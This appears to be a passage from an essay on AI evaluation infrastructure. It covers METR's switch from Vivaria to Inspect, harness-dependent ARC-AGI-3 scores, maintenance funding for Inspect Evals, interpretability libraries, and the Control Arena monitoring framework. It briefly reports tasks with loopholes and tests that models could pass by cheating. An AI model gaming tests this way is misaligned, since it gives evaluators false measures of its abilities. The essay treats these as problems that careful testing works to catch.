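METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems work on their own, built the Vivaria framework in 2023. Vivaria could run an agent on a task, show each step and let a researcher mark the important ones. METR's *Vivaria* now recommends Inspect for new projects and explains that METR is adding fewer features to the older tool. METR gave less explanation than Apollo did. It has built an open-source platform on top of Inspect for running large numbers of tests on rented computers, and it contributes code to Inspect, according to a staff member quoted in UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering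 Playbook*.

METR needed that extra platform because Inspect covers only part of what a testing organisation needs. The playbook describes five layers, and Inspect mainly provides the first. The other four isolate dangerous tests, manage connections to model providers, give researchers a workspace and run very large models. UK AISI says most teams have built these from scratch, and it has now published its methods and some of its code.

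### What changed in METR's measurements

METR is best known for estimating the time horizons of AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which revised its estimates using Inspect and a larger set of tasks (METR, 2026).

Changing the software and the tasks together could have made it impossible to tell which had moved the results. METR therefore ran five models on the old tasks in both frameworks. The table gives their time horizons in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets:

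| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 (4.2–18.1) | 6.0 (2.8–12.4) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (29–94) | 59 (27–114) |
| o3 | 94 (49–171) | 78 (39–150) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 (56–247) | 164 (71–437) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (104–1,285) | 270 (106–1,258) |

The intervals overlap heavily, but they include uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks, which was the same in both frameworks. In a stricter task-by-task comparison, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. METR suspects that these two models were sensitive to the scaffold, the prompts and code that turn a model into an agent. On the new tasks, METR ran three models in both frameworks, and each model's results were almost the same in the two.

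The new tasks made more difference than the new framework. METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, which brought the total from 170 to 228. It also revised 53. Some of the old tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let a model score well without doing the work. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while an early GPT-4 version's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. With older models doing worse and newer ones better, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

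METR thinks the new tasks probably differ a little in difficulty from the old ones, so the two trends measure slightly different things. Long tasks remain a weak point. The new set has 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

METR moved its best-known measurement to someone else's software without changing the overall result, which is mostly reassuring for other organisations thinking of switching. But two of the five models scored differently, and METR could detect this only because it ran both frameworks side by side.

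### Who uses Inspect, and what remains beside it

UK AISI counted more than 240 contributors to Inspect's main code by the time it published the playbook. One of them, supported by small grants through Manifund, planned to work for two months but stayed for seven. This contributor had 56 changes accepted across Inspect and related projects, including support for a Google agent and for tests written for another framework.

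Other groups have built software on top of Inspect, which is better evidence of adoption than a count of contributors. UK AISI's list of extensions includes tools from Transluce and Fulcrum Research for studying what agents did during a test. It also includes Petri, which Anthropic created to look for deception, flattery and cooperation with harmful requests. According to *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026), Anthropic had used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 by the time it handed the tool to Meridian in May 2026. Meridian is a non-profit that Allaire founded.

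A companion project, Inspect Evals, collects ready-made tests. UK AISI, Canada's Vector Institute and the British non-profit Arcadia Impact launched it in November 2024. It had more than 90 tests by September 2025 and later more than 200. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) based its version of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, on the copy in Inspect Evals. A UK AISI researcher pointed this out in support of a funding appeal by Arcadia Impact.

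That appeal, from autumn 2025, also described a shortfall in maintenance funding. Arcadia had asked UK AISI to pay for the equivalent of three full-time staff, up from 1.5, and got enough for 1.2. It expected to have about two-thirds of the engineering time it needed to answer users and review new code promptly, so it asked the public for $50,000 to cover three months. Donors provided the money, including Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, who thought a large funder should be giving the project hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

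A new non-profit now maintains Inspect Evals and accepts code only from contributors it has approved (Generality Labs, *Inspect Evals*, 2026). Anyone else can publish a test independently and add it to a register. This probably reduces the work of reviewing other people's code, and it lets the collection grow without one team maintaining everything. But users have to judge the quality of each listed test themselves.

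Researchers still use frameworks older than Inspect, such as EleutherAI's Evaluation Harness and Stanford's HELM, which mainly run sets of questions. Harbor, a newer framework, runs agent tests such as Terminal-Bench 2.0. Meridian has written a package that lets Inspect run Harbor's tasks without merging the two frameworks, and UK AISI's catalogue lists those tasks alongside the tests written for Inspect.

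Inspect clearly works outside the team that built it. We don't yet know whether people will use it after its funding ends, because the British government still pays for much of the work. Meridian and Generality Labs may make it less dependent on a single agency, but they also need funders.

### Why a shared framework does not make scores comparable

Two researchers can run the same test in Inspect and get very different scores. In the password example, suppose a model has an independent 40 per cent chance of finding the password on each attempt. It scores 40 per cent on average when allowed one attempt and about 78 per cent (1 − 0.6³) when allowed three. Researchers can also change the prompt, the tools, the time limit and the amount of reasoning allowed before an answer. A shared framework makes these choices easier to record and copy, but researchers still have to agree on them.

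One example is the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, which gives a model unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and scores it by how efficiently it plays compared with people. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent with the standard one, according to ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark. Mowshowitz (2026) discusses these results in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. ARC Prize has its own software for running the games, so Inspect did not cause the gap.

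OpenAI had explained the likely cause that July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its models reason privately before each move. The standard setup discarded that reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not its earlier reasoning. When the record of a game grew too long, the setup also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI instead kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

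OpenAI benefits from higher scores, and it tested only its own model, so its experiment doesn't show how much rival models would have gained. ARC Prize also had a sensible reason to use a plain setup, which treats every model alike and makes weaknesses easier to see, whereas a company can tune its own setup to the test. I think the two scores measure different things, because the standard setup gives every model the same simple memory, while the adapted one is closer to what OpenAI's customers use.

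ARC Prize now publishes results for both the standard and the adapted setup. In September, its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the previous model had scored 62.7 per cent with the standard setup, for about $26,000, and 99.9 per cent with the adapted one, for about $19,000. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", the model scored 96.7 per cent in the adapted setup, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

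Even though both scores were published, many people mistakenly compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 per cent in the adapted setup with the 7.8 per cent that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, scored in the standard one. TNW, a technology news site, admitted making this mistake in its own coverage.

### Common formats and joint tests

A common format for results would at least have made that mistake easier to spot. Inspect's logs already record a test's settings in a standard way, but other frameworks have their own formats. In early 2026 the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study AI evaluation, introduced a format called Every Eval Ever for results from any framework. It records who ran the test, which model they used, what settings they chose and the score. People can convert results into it without changing their testing software, which is much less work than adopting Inspect. Readers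 can use a complete record to see when two scores are not comparable, but not to correct for the difference.

Government institutes from several countries, including Singapore, Japan and the UK, have also tested AI agents together, and they reported on the exercise in July 2025. Some tests covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and others covered hacking. The institutes mainly wanted to improve their testing methods and did not set out to rank the models.

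A common framework helps with this kind of work because one institute can send another a test that the other can run immediately. UK AISI reports that other government institutions have adopted Inspect and its sandboxes. Institutes that use identical software still have to agree on what counts as success. For example, an agent might refuse a harmful request, or attempt it and fail through incompetence. These are very different results for safety, but a scorer that checks only whether the harm occurred would treat them the same.

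### Why interpretability tools have stayed separate

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, have not settled on one library. A framework such as Inspect can treat a model as something that receives and returns text, which nearly all language models do. An interpretability tool, however, has to access particular numbers inside the model, and each family of models organises these differently. The developers of DARPA's explainable AI toolkit had faced a similar problem.

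Suppose a researcher wants to read the output of the sixth layer of a model. Programmers count layers from zero, so this is layer 5. Its name depends on the model and the library:

```text
GPT-2, in its usual code:    transformer.h[5]
Llama, in its usual code:    model.layers[5]
Either, in TransformerLens:  blocks.5.hook_resid_post
```

TransformerLens, one of the most widely used libraries, was originally designed to rebuild each model in a standard form, so that the same experiment can run on GPT-2 or Llama with almost no changes. But somebody has to write a conversion for each new family of models. The library also rearranged some of a model's internal numbers by default. This made them easier to analyse without changing the model's answers, but the numbers no longer matched those in the original model.

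Another library, nnsight, leaves the model's own code in place and lets researchers read or alter values as the model runs. It can therefore work with a new model sooner, and researchers can send experiments to a remote server that holds a model too large for their own computers. But they have to know the names of each model's parts. A smaller library, nnterp, adds standard names on top of nnsight, so the tools are converging somewhat through a common interface.

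These libraries also serve different needs. A student working on a small model wants clear names and quick experiments, while a team studying a very large one cares more about memory and speed. The leading AI companies do not release the internals of their best models, so their interpretability teams use private tools and have less reason to support a public standard.

No public body has needed a single interpretability library the way UK AISI needed a single testing framework, but Apollo expected Inspect to add tools for tests that examine a model's internals, which might eventually create that need. For now, having several interpretability libraries is probably less of a problem than having several testing frameworks would be, because interpretability researchers are still working out which internal quantities are worth measuring.

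### The Alignment Project

UK AISI also runs a conventional grant portfolio, the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025 with about £15 million and several partners, including ARIA and Anthropic. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, and UK AISI had announced grants for 60 projects in eight countries. The grants support research on keeping advanced AI systems under control and acting as intended, ranging from complexity theory (the mathematics of how hard problems are to solve) to experiments in monitoring AI agents.

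The project has a portfolio phase but no planned convergence phase. Its call for proposals set out research questions by discipline and contained no request for grantees to combine their work into a common tool. This is sensible for much of the portfolio. A mathematician proving a theorem about oversight gains nothing from an adapter for Inspect, and ARIA's experience suggests that trying to combine dozens of theories would take up much of the researchers' time.

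In the experimental projects, by contrast, several teams may be building test environments and monitors that others would like to reuse. UK AISI already has a framework for such experiments, Control Arena, which runs on Inspect. Asking these teams to release their tests in a form that works with Control Arena would take far less effort than a merger, and the funder already employs people who could help. Grantees may do this voluntarily, since it would make their work easier for UK AISI to use.

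### Can one framework spread the same mistake to everyone?

If every organisation tests models with the same software, a bug or blind spot in it could mislead all of them at once. For example, if the standard agent in Inspect is poor at some kind of task, several testers might all conclude that a model can't do it.

Faults of this kind are documented, though I know of no case in which a bug in Inspect changed published scores at several organisations. UK AISI's list of fixes includes one for Google's Gemini models, whose long responses had been cut off at an output limit. A tester who did not notice could have mistaken a cut-off answer for a weak one. Some tests in Inspect Evals stopped working when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, released a new version of software that many tests relied on. Arcadia warned that such changes could also change how a test behaves without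 anyone noticing.

Staff at UK AISI and CAISI told Arcadia that they did not fully trust the tests in the collection and spent time checking them. They had found crashes, badly configured tools and tests that a model could pass by cheating. CAISI's reuse of the Cybench code shows how a flaw could spread from one government to another, although nobody has reported that this has happened. The closest real example is the standard setup for ARC-AGI-3, which lowered the scores of more than one OpenAI model until someone looked closely at the logs.

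Defenders of a shared framework can reply that private software has bugs too, and fewer people look for them. Arcadia's users reported faults that a single team might have missed, and UK AISI's engineers used those reports to improve Inspect. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025), by the maintainers of Inspect Evals, describes systematic quality checks and statistical methods for comparing models. These checks and methods only help if someone has time to apply them, so the shortage of maintenance money matters.

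Whether sharing is safer depends on how many organisations test the same model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a private framework has a 10 per cent chance of containing a bug that hides a dangerous ability, and a shared one has a 2 per cent chance because it has more users. If only one organisation tests the model, the shared framework is much safer. If two organisations use separate private frameworks whose bugs are independent, the chance that both miss the ability is 1 per cent, half the risk of sharing, and with five organisations the chance that all miss it is 1 in 100,000.

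Real frameworks would not be that independent, because testers often use the same questions and connect to a model in the same way. Few organisations have the resources to test every dangerous ability separately. So one well-maintained framework is likely to be the better choice for most tests, but the most important results are worth checking again in different software.

METR's comparison of Vivaria and Inspect was a check of this kind, but it will become harder to repeat as Vivaria falls out of use. Harbor could partly replace Vivaria in such checks. Its tasks already run in both Harbor and Inspect, so a tester could run the same model on the same tasks in each and investigate any large difference in the results. This could expose a mistake in the software that runs the tasks, though it would not catch one in the tasks themselves.
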